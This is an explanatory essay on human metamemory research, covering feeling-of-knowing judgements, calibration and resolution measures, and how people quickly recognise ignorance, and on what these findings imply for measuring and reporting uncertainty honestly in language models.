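# What human research on knowing that you don't know implies for honesty in language models

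## What metamemory judgements are and how their accuracy is measured

Metamemory is how people judge and manage their own memory, including what they do not know. A shopper uses it to decide whether ten items need a written list, and a witness uses it to tell the police how sure she is. Psychologists have studied it in experiments since the 1960s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce fluent answers whether or not those answers are right. Computer scientists who want models to be honest about their uncertainty have recently borrowed the psychologists' terms and some of their measures. Whether they can be applied to models depends on what the terms refer to in people and what the measures capture.

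### Two levels and a time line

Most of the field uses a framework from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990). They divide cognition into an object level, which does the remembering, and a meta-level, which models the object level by keeping a running estimate of what is in memory and how a search is going. Monitoring passes information from the object level to the meta-level, and control lets the meta-level start, continue or stop a search. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking gives no information about the other end, so a system that controls its memory also needs some monitoring.

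The estimate can be wrong, and control then relies on the wrong estimate. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they later recalled 49%. They may have misjudged their own learning, or they may have got bored and stopped before they were sure. Researchers cannot tell which from behaviour alone, so they also ask people for their judgements. Nelson and Narens treat these reports as a specialist in optics treats a telescope, as an instrument whose distortions are worth studying.

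Two metamemory judgements matter most for what follows. The feeling of knowing is a judgement, made before an answer is found, of whether one knows it or would recognise it. Retrospective confidence is a judgement, made after answering, of how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose someone is asked for the capital of Australia. On Nelson and Narens's account, a fast, preliminary feeling of knowing first determines whether the person searches memory at all. If the search turns up nothing, the feeling of knowing also helps determine whether they keep trying. If a candidate turns up, they weigh it against a threshold and either say it or hold it back. After answering, they can report their retrospective confidence.

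An experimenter can collect both judgements on the same question. In *Tip-of-the-Tongue and Feeling-of-Knowing Experiences Enhance Metacognitive Sensitivity of Confidence Evaluation* (2025), people who failed to recall an answer first rated their feeling of knowing, then chose between two options, then rated their confidence in the choice. Researchers test the feeling of knowing by how well it predicts a response still to come, and confidence by how well it separates right from wrong responses already made. A difference in accuracy between the two ratings may therefore come from the tests as well as from the mind.

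### Hart's experiment

Early introspective psychologists took trained observers' reports as direct observations of mental life. In *Metamemory*, Dunlosky and Thiede (2013) credit Joseph Hart with the first objective method for measuring the accuracy of such reports about memory. The experimenter asks a general-knowledge question, such as the capital of Finland or the name of Tarzan's girlfriend (Koriat, 1995, *Our knowledge of our own knowledge*), and the person tries to recall the answer. If recall succeeds, the experimenter moves on. If it fails, the person judges whether they would recognize the answer among wrong ones, then takes a multiple-choice test on the same question. The test has four options, according to Zimdahl (2022) in *Cues and Processes Underlying Metamemory*.

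The method works because recognition is easier than recall. The person failed to recall the answer to every question that reaches the second step, but some of those answers are still in memory, and the multiple-choice test can reveal them. In *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, Hart (1965) ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and concluded that the feeling of knowing was "a relatively accurate indicator of memory storage". Dozens of later studies used the design or a variant of it. In *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) summarized the usual result as reliably above chance but far from perfect.

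Some of the mismatch between people's feelings of knowing and their test results comes from the test itself. A person who has no idea will sometimes guess right, and a person who does not recognise the answer may still reach it by ruling out the others. Hart's result also does not show whether the feeling is based on the stored answer itself or on cues such as the familiarity of the question.

### Three ways of having no answer

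Every question in Hart's design had a right answer that somebody knew. "I can't answer that" can also apply to questions without such an answer, and there are three cases to distinguish.

Some questions are unanswerable, meaning nobody could answer them as put. "My train leaves at noon; when does it arrive?" leaves out necessary information, and "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" falsely assumes he won more than one. Koriat's example of a question that gets a quick "I have no idea" instead asks for the phone number of Woody Allen's parents, which somebody knew but the person being asked doesn't.

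Only the phone number question requires a judgement about the limits of one's own memory. A careful reader can reject the train question from its wording, and the Einstein question by knowing something about Einstein. Hart could not have used either of them, since a multiple-choice test needs a correct option. The distinction also applies to language models. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, group questions beyond a model's knowledge with unanswerable questions when they mention training models to detect them. A model could become good at detecting unanswerable questions by recognising defects in the questions, and remain poor at detecting questions beyond its knowledge.

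### Calibration and resolution

These judgements can be accurate in two senses, which an invented example illustrates. A person fails to recall the answers to 80 questions, rates their feeling of knowing for each one as high or low, and then takes the recognition test.

| Feeling of knowing | Recognised | Not recognised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Low | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 45 | 35 | 80 |

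Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. Assessing it requires numbers, so suppose "high" meant a 90% chance of recognising the answer and "low" meant 60%. The actual rates were 75% and 37.5%, so this person is overconfident in both rows. If the labels had meant 75% and 37.5%, calibration would have been perfect.

Resolution is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. It is the same in both versions of the story, because relabelling the rows doesn't move any item between them. Calibration can also be good when there is no resolution. Someone who gave every question a 56% chance would match the overall rate of 45 in 80 almost exactly, but their ratings wouldn't show which answers they would recognise.

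Psychologists mostly measure resolution with gamma, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1 with 0 as chance. Take every possible pair made of one recognised and one unrecognised item. A pair is concordant if the recognised item got the higher feeling of knowing, and discordant if it got the lower. In the table the concordant pairs number 30 × 25 = 750, and the discordant pairs 15 × 10 = 150. Then

gamma = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant) = (750 − 150) / (750 + 150) = 0.67.

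Machine-learning researchers mostly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 as guessing. There are 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs in all, so besides the 900 already counted there are 675 ties, in which both items got the same rating. AUROC gives each tie half a point:

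AUROC = (750 + 675 / 2) / 1,575 = 0.69.

The gamma of 0.67 and the AUROC of 0.69 are close only by coincidence, because the two scales have different zero points and gamma ignores ties. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, show that without ties gamma would equal 2 × AUROC − 1, which is 0.38 for an AUROC of 0.69. Coarse ratings create ties, which tend to inflate gamma. In one hypothetical data set, the same judgements gave a gamma of 0.904 when sorted into ten confidence bands and 0.932 when sorted into two. In their simulations, the pair-counting formula generally overestimated the true gamma and the conversion from AUROC generally underestimated it, but the conversion was usually closer. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, add that a person's general readiness to give high ratings affects gamma but, in theory, not AUROC.

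Real people do worse than the invented one. Nelson and colleagues found an average gamma of 0.29 among 32 students. Dunlosky and Thiede cite a study in which the average correlation between feeling of knowing and recognition was 0.35 for younger adults and 0.46 for older ones. These figures are not directly comparable with those for language models. Steyvers and Peters report an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, which equals a gamma of about 0.56 if there are no ties. That score came from judging answers across a whole test, whereas Hart's method discards every question the person could answer outright, and those are the questions on which it is easiest to know that one knows. The higher gamma therefore doesn't show that GPT-3.5 judged its own knowledge better than students do.

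Gamma and AUROC also tend to rise when the task is easier, so a more knowledgeable person or model can look more self-aware than it is. Meta-d′ corrects for this by converting the confidence ratings into the level of task performance at which an ideal judge of its own answers would have produced them. Dividing that level by the actual one (d′) gives a ratio, and a ratio of 1 means the ratings used all the evidence behind the answers. The correction is useful but incomplete. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on large sets of human data and found none with every desirable property.

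### Reading a language model's confidence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Many current models first write out a long stretch of reasoning in the same way. This process doesn't require a separate step in which the model assesses whether it knows the answer. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models may not make this second-order assessment unless prompted to. Researchers therefore need to test whether models have the meta-level that Nelson and Narens could assume in people.

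Researchers look for a model's confidence in three places. The first is the token probabilities, which show how much probability the model gave to the answer it produced. These are easy to compute, but they apply to a particular wording, so an answer that can be phrased five ways may have its probability spread over all five. In a variant called P(True), researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability of the token for "true".

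Stated confidence is what a model writes, in words or as a percentage, when someone asks how sure it is. It seems to reflect more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined the internal activity of a Gemma model at the line break just after its answer. That activity accounted for a further 38% of the variation in stated confidence after the researchers had allowed for the token probabilities.

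The remaining method is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) the researchers record the activity at one layer of the network, a long list of numbers *h*, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

probability that the answer is correct = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They fit the weights on questions for which they already know whether the model was right, then test the probe on others. They train one set of probes on activity recorded before the model works out its solution and another on activity recorded after, which gives a rough counterpart to the two human judgements. A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about correctness. It does not show that the model uses that information for anything.

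Researchers disagree about which way of reading a model's confidence is best. Steyvers and Peters write that token likelihoods consistently have better resolution than stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that favour each, and finds that which one does better can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers are identical. Part of the disagreement may be only apparent, since one prominent result in favour of stated confidence concerns calibration rather than resolution.

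### Accurate reports and faithful ones

All the measures so far compare a judgement with the facts. One can also compare what a speaker says with the speaker's internal state. A report of uncertainty is faithful if it matches that state, whether or not the state is accurate. According to *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), most work on calibration in language models has compared confidence only with the facts.

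Nelson and Narens mention people who, asked for the capital of Australia, retrieve Sydney and so have a mistaken feeling of knowing. Suppose a model, asked the same question twenty times, answers "Sydney" nineteen times and says it is about 95% sure. The capital is Canberra, so the report is badly wrong, but it is faithful because the model's answers are that concentrated. Now suppose its developers train it to hedge about geography, and it says "possibly Sydney, but I'm not certain" while still answering "Sydney" nineteen times in twenty. The new report gives the user a better warning, but it no longer matches the state behind it.

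*MetaFaith* (2025) turns this into a score, following earlier work by Yona and colleagues. The method splits a response into assertions and estimates the model's internal confidence in each one. It also estimates the decisiveness of the wording, meaning how likely a reader would think the assertion is to be true, judging from the language alone. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the two. The paper's example is a sentence calling Obama an American politician, "possibly born in 1961". If the model were 90% confident of the year and readers took "possibly" to mean 50%, the gap would be 0.4, even though 1961 is correct.

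*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models get 0.5 to 0.7 on a version of the score that weights all levels of internal confidence equally. These scores are poor, since a model that stated everything as certain would get about 0.5. Its wording would match its internal confidence when it was certain, and the mismatch would grow as its confidence fell.

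The score depends on what one accepts as the internal state. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* uses output consistency, which is how consistently a model gives the same answer, right or wrong, when asked the same question repeatedly. A probe or the token probabilities might give a different figure for the same assertion, so a report could be faithful to one measure and not to another. Human confidence presents a similar difficulty. Nelson and Narens describe a person who has two plausible answers in mind, feels strongly about each, and may give only one. She may report low confidence in it because she knows the other could be right, so an experimenter would be mistaken to treat her rating as a direct measure of how strongly that answer had come to mind.

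## How people recognise quickly that they do not know

People often say "I don't know" at once, as they do when asked Koriat's question about the phone number of Woody Allen's parents. The simplest account of ignorance, that a person searches memory and fails to find an answer, cannot fully explain this speed. If people had to search all of memory before giving up, they would take longest over the questions they cannot answer.

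In *Knowing Not* (1976), Paul Kolers and Sandra Palef measured how quickly people made judgements about nouns and about whether they had visited particular cities. If people had to search memory and fail before answering "no", that answer should be slow. In *Controlled Processes in Voluntary Remembering* (2008), Koriat, Goldsmith and Halamish cite the 1976 study alongside later evidence that people say "I don't know" faster when they can find nothing relevant than when they can find something.

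A quick "no" can come from a search that fails early. *Have you been to Paris?* (1979) timed people as they said whether they had been to various cities and countries abroad. The times fitted a search that goes through countries first and cities second. Someone who has never been to Peru can then reject Lima by checking the country, without going through every city they have visited. In a second experiment, people memorised a set of places and imagined having been there, and the results followed the structure of what they had memorised. A fast "no" about a city may therefore show only that the person's memory is well organised.

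### Two routes to "I don't know"

Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey proposed a more general explanation in *Decisions about Ignorance* (1981). In their model, a person first searches memory for anything relevant to the question. If the search finds nothing, the person says "I don't know" at once. If it finds some facts, the person examines them in detail to see whether they settle the question. This takes time, so the person is slower to say "I don't know" when the facts turn out to be insufficient.

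Two of their questions illustrate the difference. In 1981 hardly anyone had any information about whether Margaret Thatcher used an electric toothbrush, so people could immediately say they didn't know. "Is Kiev in the Ukraine?" could take longer, because a person might remember that Kiev was a Soviet city and that Ukraine was a Soviet republic, and try to work out the answer before giving up.

Most people knew plenty about Thatcher and about toothbrushes, but nothing that connected the two. Glucksberg and McCloskey created the same situation in the laboratory. Their participants learned facts such as "Bill has a rifle" and then judged related statements. For "Bill has a pencil", the correct response was "don't know", since Bill might or might not have one as well. Correct "don't know" responses were faster than "true" and "false" responses. Glucksberg and McCloskey's explanation was that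 people could reply as soon as they found no connection between Bill and pencils. Relevant but uninformative facts slowed the "don't know" response, as Hampton, Aina and colleagues explain in *The Rumsfeld Effect* (2012).

The slowing is weak evidence for the model, because people who checked every fact would also take longer when there were more facts to check. The speed of "don't know" compared with "true" and "false" is harder to explain as a failed search. But the laboratory task may have made ignorance unusually easy to recognise. Participants had recently learned a limited set of facts and were told to say "don't know" to anything those facts left open. They could have been judging that a statement was not on the list, which is simpler than judging that they had never learned it. The questions about Thatcher and Kiev avoid this problem, because nobody had studied a list for them.

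Klin, Guzmán and Levine tested the idea with stories in *Knowing That You Don't Know* (1997), which reports six experiments. Readers answered two types of question to which the right response was "don't know". For explicit questions, the story had said that the answer was unknown, while for implicit questions it had given no information about the answer. To invent an example, a story might say that nobody knew who had sent a letter, and never mention the colour of the envelope.

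In certain conditions, readers answered the implicit questions faster than the explicit ones, even though the explicit ones might seem easier because the reader has only to remember what the story said. Apparently, having a stored statement that one doesn't know something can make one slower to admit it. Glucksberg and McCloskey's model predicts this, because the statement is relevant and so the reader stops to examine it.

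Klin and colleagues also found that the speed of the implicit responses was related to how familiar the question was. They took this to support a slightly different account of the fast route, in which people quickly check how familiar the question feels before they look for any facts. The two accounts are difficult to separate because a question about something the story never mentioned will usually seem unfamiliar too. The toothbrush question suggests that familiarity with the individual words cannot be enough, since "Thatcher" and "toothbrush" are both very familiar. If people reject the question on a feeling, the feeling must be about the two words together.

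A fast "don't know" is a decision to stop searching, whatever triggers it, and the answer may still be in memory. Koriat and colleagues point out that an early "don't know" does not seem to stop automatic associations that may eventually bring the answer to mind.

### Concluding "no" from finding nothing

When people find nothing in memory, they sometimes answer "no" rather than "I don't know". Someone who remembers no trip to Lima will normally say that they have never been there, and will normally be right, because people remember going to Peru. The same person remembers nothing about Thatcher's toothbrush, but does not conclude that Thatcher never had one, because they would not expect to know about it.

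Gentner and Collins studied this step in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge* (1981). In a lack-of-knowledge inference, a person concludes that something is false or never happened because they would remember it otherwise. One man they interviewed was certain he had never shaken hands with Richard Nixon. When they asked why, he replied, "It's not something that one would forget." He added that he had seen Kennedy and Johnson in person, so his memory for presidents seemed to be working.

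Their first experiment measured how strongly people make the inference. Fourteen undergraduates read short scenarios and rated how likely something was, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). Some versions asked only for a likelihood, such as how likely it is that someone who has seen an oriole and a starling has also seen a robin. Others added that the person did not remember ever seeing one. Gentner and Collins also varied how memorable the fact was, for example by replacing the robin with a wren. The average ratings across ten scenarios were as follows.

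| | Likelihood alone | Person does not remember it |
|---|---|---|
| More memorable fact | 2.39 | −0.97 |
| Less memorable fact | 0.12 | −0.59 |
| All facts | 1.26 | −0.78 |

The missing memory changed the raters' answer from "probably" to "probably not". It lowered the ratings by 3.36 points for memorable facts and by only 0.71 for less memorable ones. The average rating was −0.10, close to neutral, when the person who could not remember was a novice, and −1.46 when the person was an expert. The raters evidently thought that an expert who had seen a robin would know it.

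Probability theory recommends the same pattern. Let *p* be the chance that the person has seen the bird, before one hears anything about their memory, and *r* the chance that they would remember it if they had. Assume that they never remember a bird they have not seen. Then

probability of having seen it, given no memory = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose a robin has *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.95, and a wren has *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2. The robin's probability falls from 90% to 31%, while the wren's falls only from 50% to 44%. The robin starts out more likely than the wren and ends up less likely, as the memorable facts did in the table. The reversal in the table is weak evidence because the difference between −0.97 and −0.59 was not statistically significant, but the larger fall for memorable facts was significant.

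One limitation is that the ratings concern other people's memories. Gentner and Collins used scenarios because they could not easily manipulate what their participants knew. The novice in the bird scenario was also five years old, so raters may have attributed her missing memory to her age. However, two studies that Gentner and Collins cite found a similar pattern in people's own memories. Participants took recognition tests on word lists or on the objects in a room, and they were most confident in rejecting items that they would have expected to remember.

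The inference requires people to know which subjects they know well. Gentner and Collins suspected that people learn this while searching their memory. Someone who tries to remember a robin and comes up with a dozen other birds could conclude that they know a lot about birds, and that failing to remember a robin is therefore informative. A second experiment, with 14 other students, varied how many similar items the person in the scenario could remember and ruled this explanation out.

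### Whether inferring absence needs a model of one's own mind

Mazor argues in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (2025) that every conclusion that something is absent depends on a belief about oneself. His example is a shopper looking for durian, a fruit with a very strong smell, who smells nothing and begins to think that the shop has none. Worried that her nose may be blocked, she sniffs a mandarin and finds that she can smell it. She is now more confident that there is no durian, although she has learned only about her sense of smell and nothing new about the shop's stock.

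Mazor calls the knowledge behind such inferences a self-model, a simplified representation of one's own perception and thinking that lets a person predict what they would notice or remember. People can use it without being able to describe it. On Mazor's account, someone who sees that there is no glass of water on the desk relies on the belief that they would have seen a glass if it had been there, even though they do not go through an argument about their eyesight.

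This account helps explain why some judgements of absence are fast and others slow. People looking for faint targets on a screen tend to be slower to report that a target was absent than that it was present, and less confident even when they are right. A faint target is easy to miss, so failing to see one is weak evidence that it was absent. A handshake with Nixon would be hard to forget, so failing to remember one is strong evidence that it never happened. Mazor argues that absence is easy to judge when a person knows exactly what they would have found. For example, the missing J is obvious in the sequence H, I, K, L.

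He finds further support in experiments that make targets hard to see by distracting people instead of degrading the image. In these experiments, the gap in confidence between "present" and "absent" answers shrinks, and sometimes reverses. This may be because people can tell when their attention has lapsed, and so know when they might have missed a target, but cannot tell when noise in the image has hidden one.

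It is less clear that a quick "I don't know" needs a self-model. A person could follow a rule such as "if the question feels unfamiliar, say you don't know". Mazor argues that accounts based on such rules either don't fit the evidence or tacitly assume a self-model, since the rule works only if the things a person knows feel familiar. But someone could learn the rule from experience without being able to predict how their memory would behave in a new situation, and that ability is part of what Mazor means by a model. Gentner and Collins's ratings are better evidence for a real model, because their participants considered both how memorable the fact was and how expert the person was. However, those participants had time to reason about a written story, and people who answer immediately may be doing something much simpler.

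### How fast "don't know" is outside the laboratory's fact lists

Coane and Umanath, in *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults* (2021), collected answers to 421 questions from 54 to 67 people per question. Participants could give an answer, say "don't know" or say "don't remember", and the researchers let them decide how the last two differed. "Don't know" responses took 11.4 seconds on average, while correct answers, wrong answers and "don't remember" responses all took about 18 seconds.

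Typing an answer usually takes longer than typing "DK" for "don't know", which could explain some of the difference. It cannot explain why "don't remember" responses were slow, because people typed only "DR" for those. The times fit the two-stage model if people say "don't remember" when they find something relevant but get no further, and "don't know" when they find little or nothing.

How quickly people recognise that they don't know also varies by degrees. Nelson and colleagues found in both of their experiments that people with a stronger feeling of knowing searched for longer before they gave up. In 2008, Singer and Tiede asked one group of people whether they had probably once known the answer to each question, then timed a different group deciding whether they knew it. The second group took longer to say "don't know" to the questions that the first group thought they had once known.

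Singer and Tiede compared the time people spent searching for an answer with other people's feeling of knowing, so the search time could not have influenced the feeling. This makes it more plausible that the feeling governs the search, but does not prove it, because a question that brings a lot to mind could both seem answerable and take a long time to work through. Singer and Tiede also had people judge quickly whether they expected to find the answer. In *It's Time to Opt Out* (2026), Ackerman notes that people took almost the same time to predict failure ("no") as success ("yes").

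People seem to find it harder to recognise that they don't know an answer when they have to work it out rather than recall it. Ackerman reanalysed data from her earlier study, in which people could click "I don't know" on problems they could not solve. The 44 participants who both answered and opted out took an average of 44.2 seconds to opt out and 25.6 seconds to submit an answer. In another team's study, however, people working on Raven matrices, puzzles in which one has to find the missing piece of a pattern, took an average of 23.7 seconds to opt out and 25.0 seconds to answer.

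Ackerman sees some efficiency in her own figures, because people gave up a little sooner than they might have. The longest time each person spent before opting out averaged 69.6 seconds, compared with 74.9 seconds before answering. The difference is small, though, and may be partly an artefact. The longest of a few times tends to be shorter than the longest of many, and people in that study opted out on only about a quarter of the word puzzles and less than a tenth of the other problems.

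It makes sense that people would take longer to admit they don't know the answer to a puzzle than to a factual question. A factual question can connect with nothing in memory, as the one about the toothbrush did, whereas a puzzle gives people information to work with, so they can always try another idea.

### Which kinds of ignorance are stable

If people really recognise what they do not know, they should recognise it again later. Hampton and colleagues tested this by giving 32 students the same 150 statements twice, a week apart. Half of the students had to choose between "true" and "false". The others could also choose "not 100% sure either way", and were told to use "true" and "false" only when they were completely certain.

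If people can separate the facts they know from the ones they don't, the extra option should make their answers more consistent, because they no longer have to guess. But someone who is unsure whether an olive is a fruit may be equally unsure whether they are sure, in which case the option would only replace one hard decision with another. Hampton's team compare this to a jury, whose members find it no easier to decide whether guilt is beyond reasonable doubt than to decide which side has the better case.

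The effect of the third option depended on the subject. For general knowledge, consistency was 82% in the group with two options and 90% in the group with three. For category statements, such as whether something counts as a fruit or a sport, it was 82% and 81%. The third option also made no difference for statements about the students' own lives. Hampton's team conclude that what Donald Rumsfeld called "known unknowns", the things we know we don't know, are largely confined to factual knowledge.

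The improvement from 82% to 90% may be partly a result of how consistency was calculated. To compare the groups, the researchers merged "not sure" with "false" when measuring the consistency of "true", and with "true" when measuring the consistency of "false". Merging can make one category much larger than the other, which makes answers more likely to match by chance. The category statements went through the same calculation but showed no gain, so this is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Students' certainty about facts also changed over time. A week later, they gave the same answer to only 79% of the general-knowledge statements they had first called "100% sure it's true".

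The two-stage model offers an explanation of the contrast. Someone who has never heard of the fact in a general-knowledge statement finds nothing relevant in memory, and will find nothing if asked again next week. Someone deciding whether olives are fruit always finds relevant facts, such as that olives grow on trees but people do not eat them for dessert. The person has to weigh these facts each time, and the result can change.

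Personal history is a more surprising exception, given how confidently the man in Gentner and Collins's study denied meeting Nixon. But when people remember nothing about an event that would have been memorable, they tend to conclude that it did not happen and answer "false". They use "not sure" for events about which they remember something, and they have to weigh that evidence, as they do with olives. Hampton's team had similar reasons for expecting autobiography to give similar results to categories, though they had made no firm prediction. They also caution that the statements they used may not be representative of each topic, so the differences between topics could be ones of degree.

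### Questions that nobody could answer

People are worse at noticing that nobody can answer a question than at noticing the limits of their own memory. In *Does Anyone Know the Answer to that Question?* (2016), Karlsson, Allwood and Buratti asked 476 people to judge 22 questions. About half judged whether each question was answerable today, and the others judged when, if ever, it could be answered. A few were geometry and physics problems that looked like school exercises but left out information needed to solve them.

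People rated these incomplete problems as less answerable than questions that almost everyone would consider answerable, but more answerable than questions that divide opinion. The researchers had expected many people to assume, from their experience at school, that elementary calculations can be done. There were too few incomplete problems for a statistical comparison, but many participants seem to have judged them by the type of question they resembled, without checking whether the problems could be solved.

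Something similar happens to witnesses. Karlsson and colleagues mention research in which people watch a video and then answer questions, some about details the video did not show. People are generally poor at identifying these questions. Under the two-stage model, this may be because a witness who has watched a robbery has plenty of relevant memories to examine, even if none of them contains the detail in question.

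Psychologists have studied false assumptions most thoroughly with the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Büttner's thesis *Moses and the Ark* (2002) tabulates two decades of experiments on this "Moses illusion". In the first, by Erickson and Mattson in 1981, people missed the error 52.3% of the time, though the experiment used only four such questions. Later experiments that used questions mostly found error rates between about a quarter and two-fifths. Many of the studies, including the first, checked that participants knew the correct fact.

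The preliminary search that lets people quickly say "I don't know" does not help them notice the mistake in "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" The search detects a lack of relevant information, but this question brings a lot of relevant information to mind, and the answer "two" fits nearly all of it. To notice the mistake, a person has to compare Moses, the name in the question, with Noah, the name in the story, and they can answer without doing so.

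Better knowledge does little to prevent the illusion. In two experiments by Reder and Kusbit, people who had just studied the relevant facts answered faster and more accurately but still missed 31% of the errors, compared with 35% for facts they had not studied. Drawing attention to the wrong word works much better. In a French study that used statements, people missed 9.2% of errors when the sentence began with a phrase like "It was Moses who", and 34.1% when the opening phrase emphasised a different word. Asking for accuracy also helps, though people still miss many errors. In a Dutch experiment, stressing accuracy reduced the share of errors missed from 32.9% to 18.3%.

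People are also less likely to notice a wrong word when it suits the subject. Barton and Sanford asked people where the survivors of an accident should be buried, although survivors do not need burying. Between 73% and 93% noticed the problem, depending on the wording, when the accident was a bicycle crash, but only 26% to 46% did when it was a plane crash. People expect to hear about both survivors and burials after a plane crash.

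## What the feeling of knowing is based on

Hart found that people who cannot recall an answer can predict, better than chance, whether they will recognise it. They might do this by detecting the stored answer, by noticing that the question feels familiar, or by judging from whatever comes to mind as they search. All three explanations predict that the feeling of knowing will usually be right, so psychologists have looked for situations in which the explanations predict different mistakes.

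### Detecting the stored answer

Hart favoured direct access, in which a special monitor detects whether an answer is in memory without retrieving it. Koriat compares the monitor to the directory of a computer disk, which lists the names of the files so that the computer can report "file not found" without opening any of them. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned.

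A monitor of this kind should respond to the right answer even while the person is thinking of a wrong one. Koriat describes struggling for a whole day to remember the author of a book on thinking. The letters W and N came to mind and, less surely, S. When a friend suggested Wason, Koriat saw at once that the name was wrong, but also that the letters had probably come from it. He put them aside and within minutes remembered the right name, McKellar. If he had direct access, his earlier feeling of knowing came from McKellar, but it may instead have come from the letters, and so from Wason.

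Hart's procedure cannot easily settle the matter. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, gives the example of asking people to name the tiny principality between France and Spain. A person who says "Andorra" and a person who says "Liechtenstein" have both found an answer, and neither may be sure of it, but the procedure counts only "Liechtenstein" as a failure to remember. The experimenter then asks the second person for a feeling-of-knowing judgement, and that person can guess from the request that the answer was wrong.

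### Familiarity with the question

Lynne Reder proposed in 1987 that a quick feeling of knowing comes from cue familiarity, which is how familiar the question's words feel, whether or not one knows the answer. People then use the feeling to decide how to tackle the question. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) summarise the early evidence in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*. Reder had people judge how common various words were, then put some of those words into general-knowledge questions. Seeing the words beforehand strengthened the feeling of knowing without a matching improvement in recall or recognition of the answers.

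Arithmetic offers a cleaner test because an experimenter can make the parts of a problem familiar without teaching its answer. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), Reder and Ritter had people look at a problem and quickly indicate whether they could retrieve the answer or would have to work it out. People who had practiced 25 + 39 were more likely to say they knew the answers to 25 + 46 and 25 × 39, problems they had never seen. "Know" responses increased with the number of times people had seen the parts of the problem, and did not depend on whether the answer was available in memory. Reder and Ritter concluded that an early feeling of knowing does not come only from starting to retrieve the answer.

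Someone who has practised 25 + 39 might think of 64 on seeing 25 × 39 and mistake it for the answer. The feeling of knowing would then come from a retrieved answer, though a wrong one. A 1997 follow-up study makes this less likely, because repeated exposure to problems strengthened the feeling even when people had not had enough time to find the answers and so had no old answer to bring to mind.

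Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim obtained a similar result with words in 1993. People learned two lists of word pairs and later saw the first word of a pair as a cue for the second. When they failed to recall a word from the second list, they judged whether they would recognise it. According to Koriat and Levy-Sadot, these judgements were higher if the cue had also appeared in the first list, but repeating the answers across lists had no such effect. The direct-access account predicts roughly the opposite, because repeating an answer should make it easier to detect, while repeating a cue with a different answer should not.

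Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (1992), found that recall and the feeling of knowing can change separately. In two experiments with word pairs, some people produced the second word of each pair themselves while others only read it. Producing the word improved recall but left the feeling of knowing unchanged. In an earlier task, people had also rated how pleasant half of the cues (the first words of the pairs) were. Rating a cue strengthened the feeling but did not improve recall. The pattern was less clear with general-knowledge questions. In one experiment, showing people the answer also strengthened the feeling.

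These results count against direct access, but some do not show that familiarity is the cause. Koriat and Levy-Sadot mention an experiment in which people felt surer of recognising a state capital after seeing other cities in the same state. The other cities may have made the state feel familiar, or they may have come to mind as possible answers. Even in the word-pair study, one experiment found that repeating the cues led people to produce more answers, both right and wrong.

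A language model would be using a similar cue if its response depended on whether it recognised a name in the question, regardless of whether it had the requested fact.

### What comes to mind during the search

Koriat's own account emphasises accessibility, the amount of partial information, right or wrong, that comes to mind during a search of memory. Someone trying to remember a name may come up with its first letter, a word it rhymes with, or the place where they last heard it. On this account, people cannot directly tell which of these fragments are right, so they judge whether they know the name by how many fragments come to mind and how easily.

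To count the fragments, Koriat showed 30 students 40 strings of four consonants, such as TLBN, for one second each. After each string, the students named the colours of words for 18 seconds, which stopped them rehearsing, and then reported as many letters as they could. They earned a point for each right letter but nothing for that string if any letter was wrong, which discouraged guessing. They then rated their chances of picking out the string from eight options, on a scale from 0 to 100, and took the test. Unlike Hart, Koriat collected the rating every time, even when the student had recalled the whole string.

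| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average feeling of knowing | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

Koriat then separated the effects of right and wrong letters. Among trials with the same number of wrong letters, the feeling of knowing was stronger when students reported more right ones, in all 20 comparisons. When the number of right letters was the same, the feeling was also stronger with more wrong letters in 19 of 20 comparisons, but recognition fell in 15 of 19.

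The comparison has to hold the number of right letters constant. Without that control, students who reported more wrong letters generally gave lower ratings, because wrong letters tended to replace right ones.

The feeling of knowing was a reasonable guide to recognition, with an average gamma of 0.55, even though wrong letters strengthened it and went with worse recognition. Its accuracy came from the accuracy of the students' memories, since 88.8% of the letters they reported were right. A student who came up with three letters usually had mostly right ones, and so had a good chance of recognising the string. Students with better memories also judged them better. Gamma averaged 0.67 for the 16 who recognised the most strings and 0.40 for the other 14.

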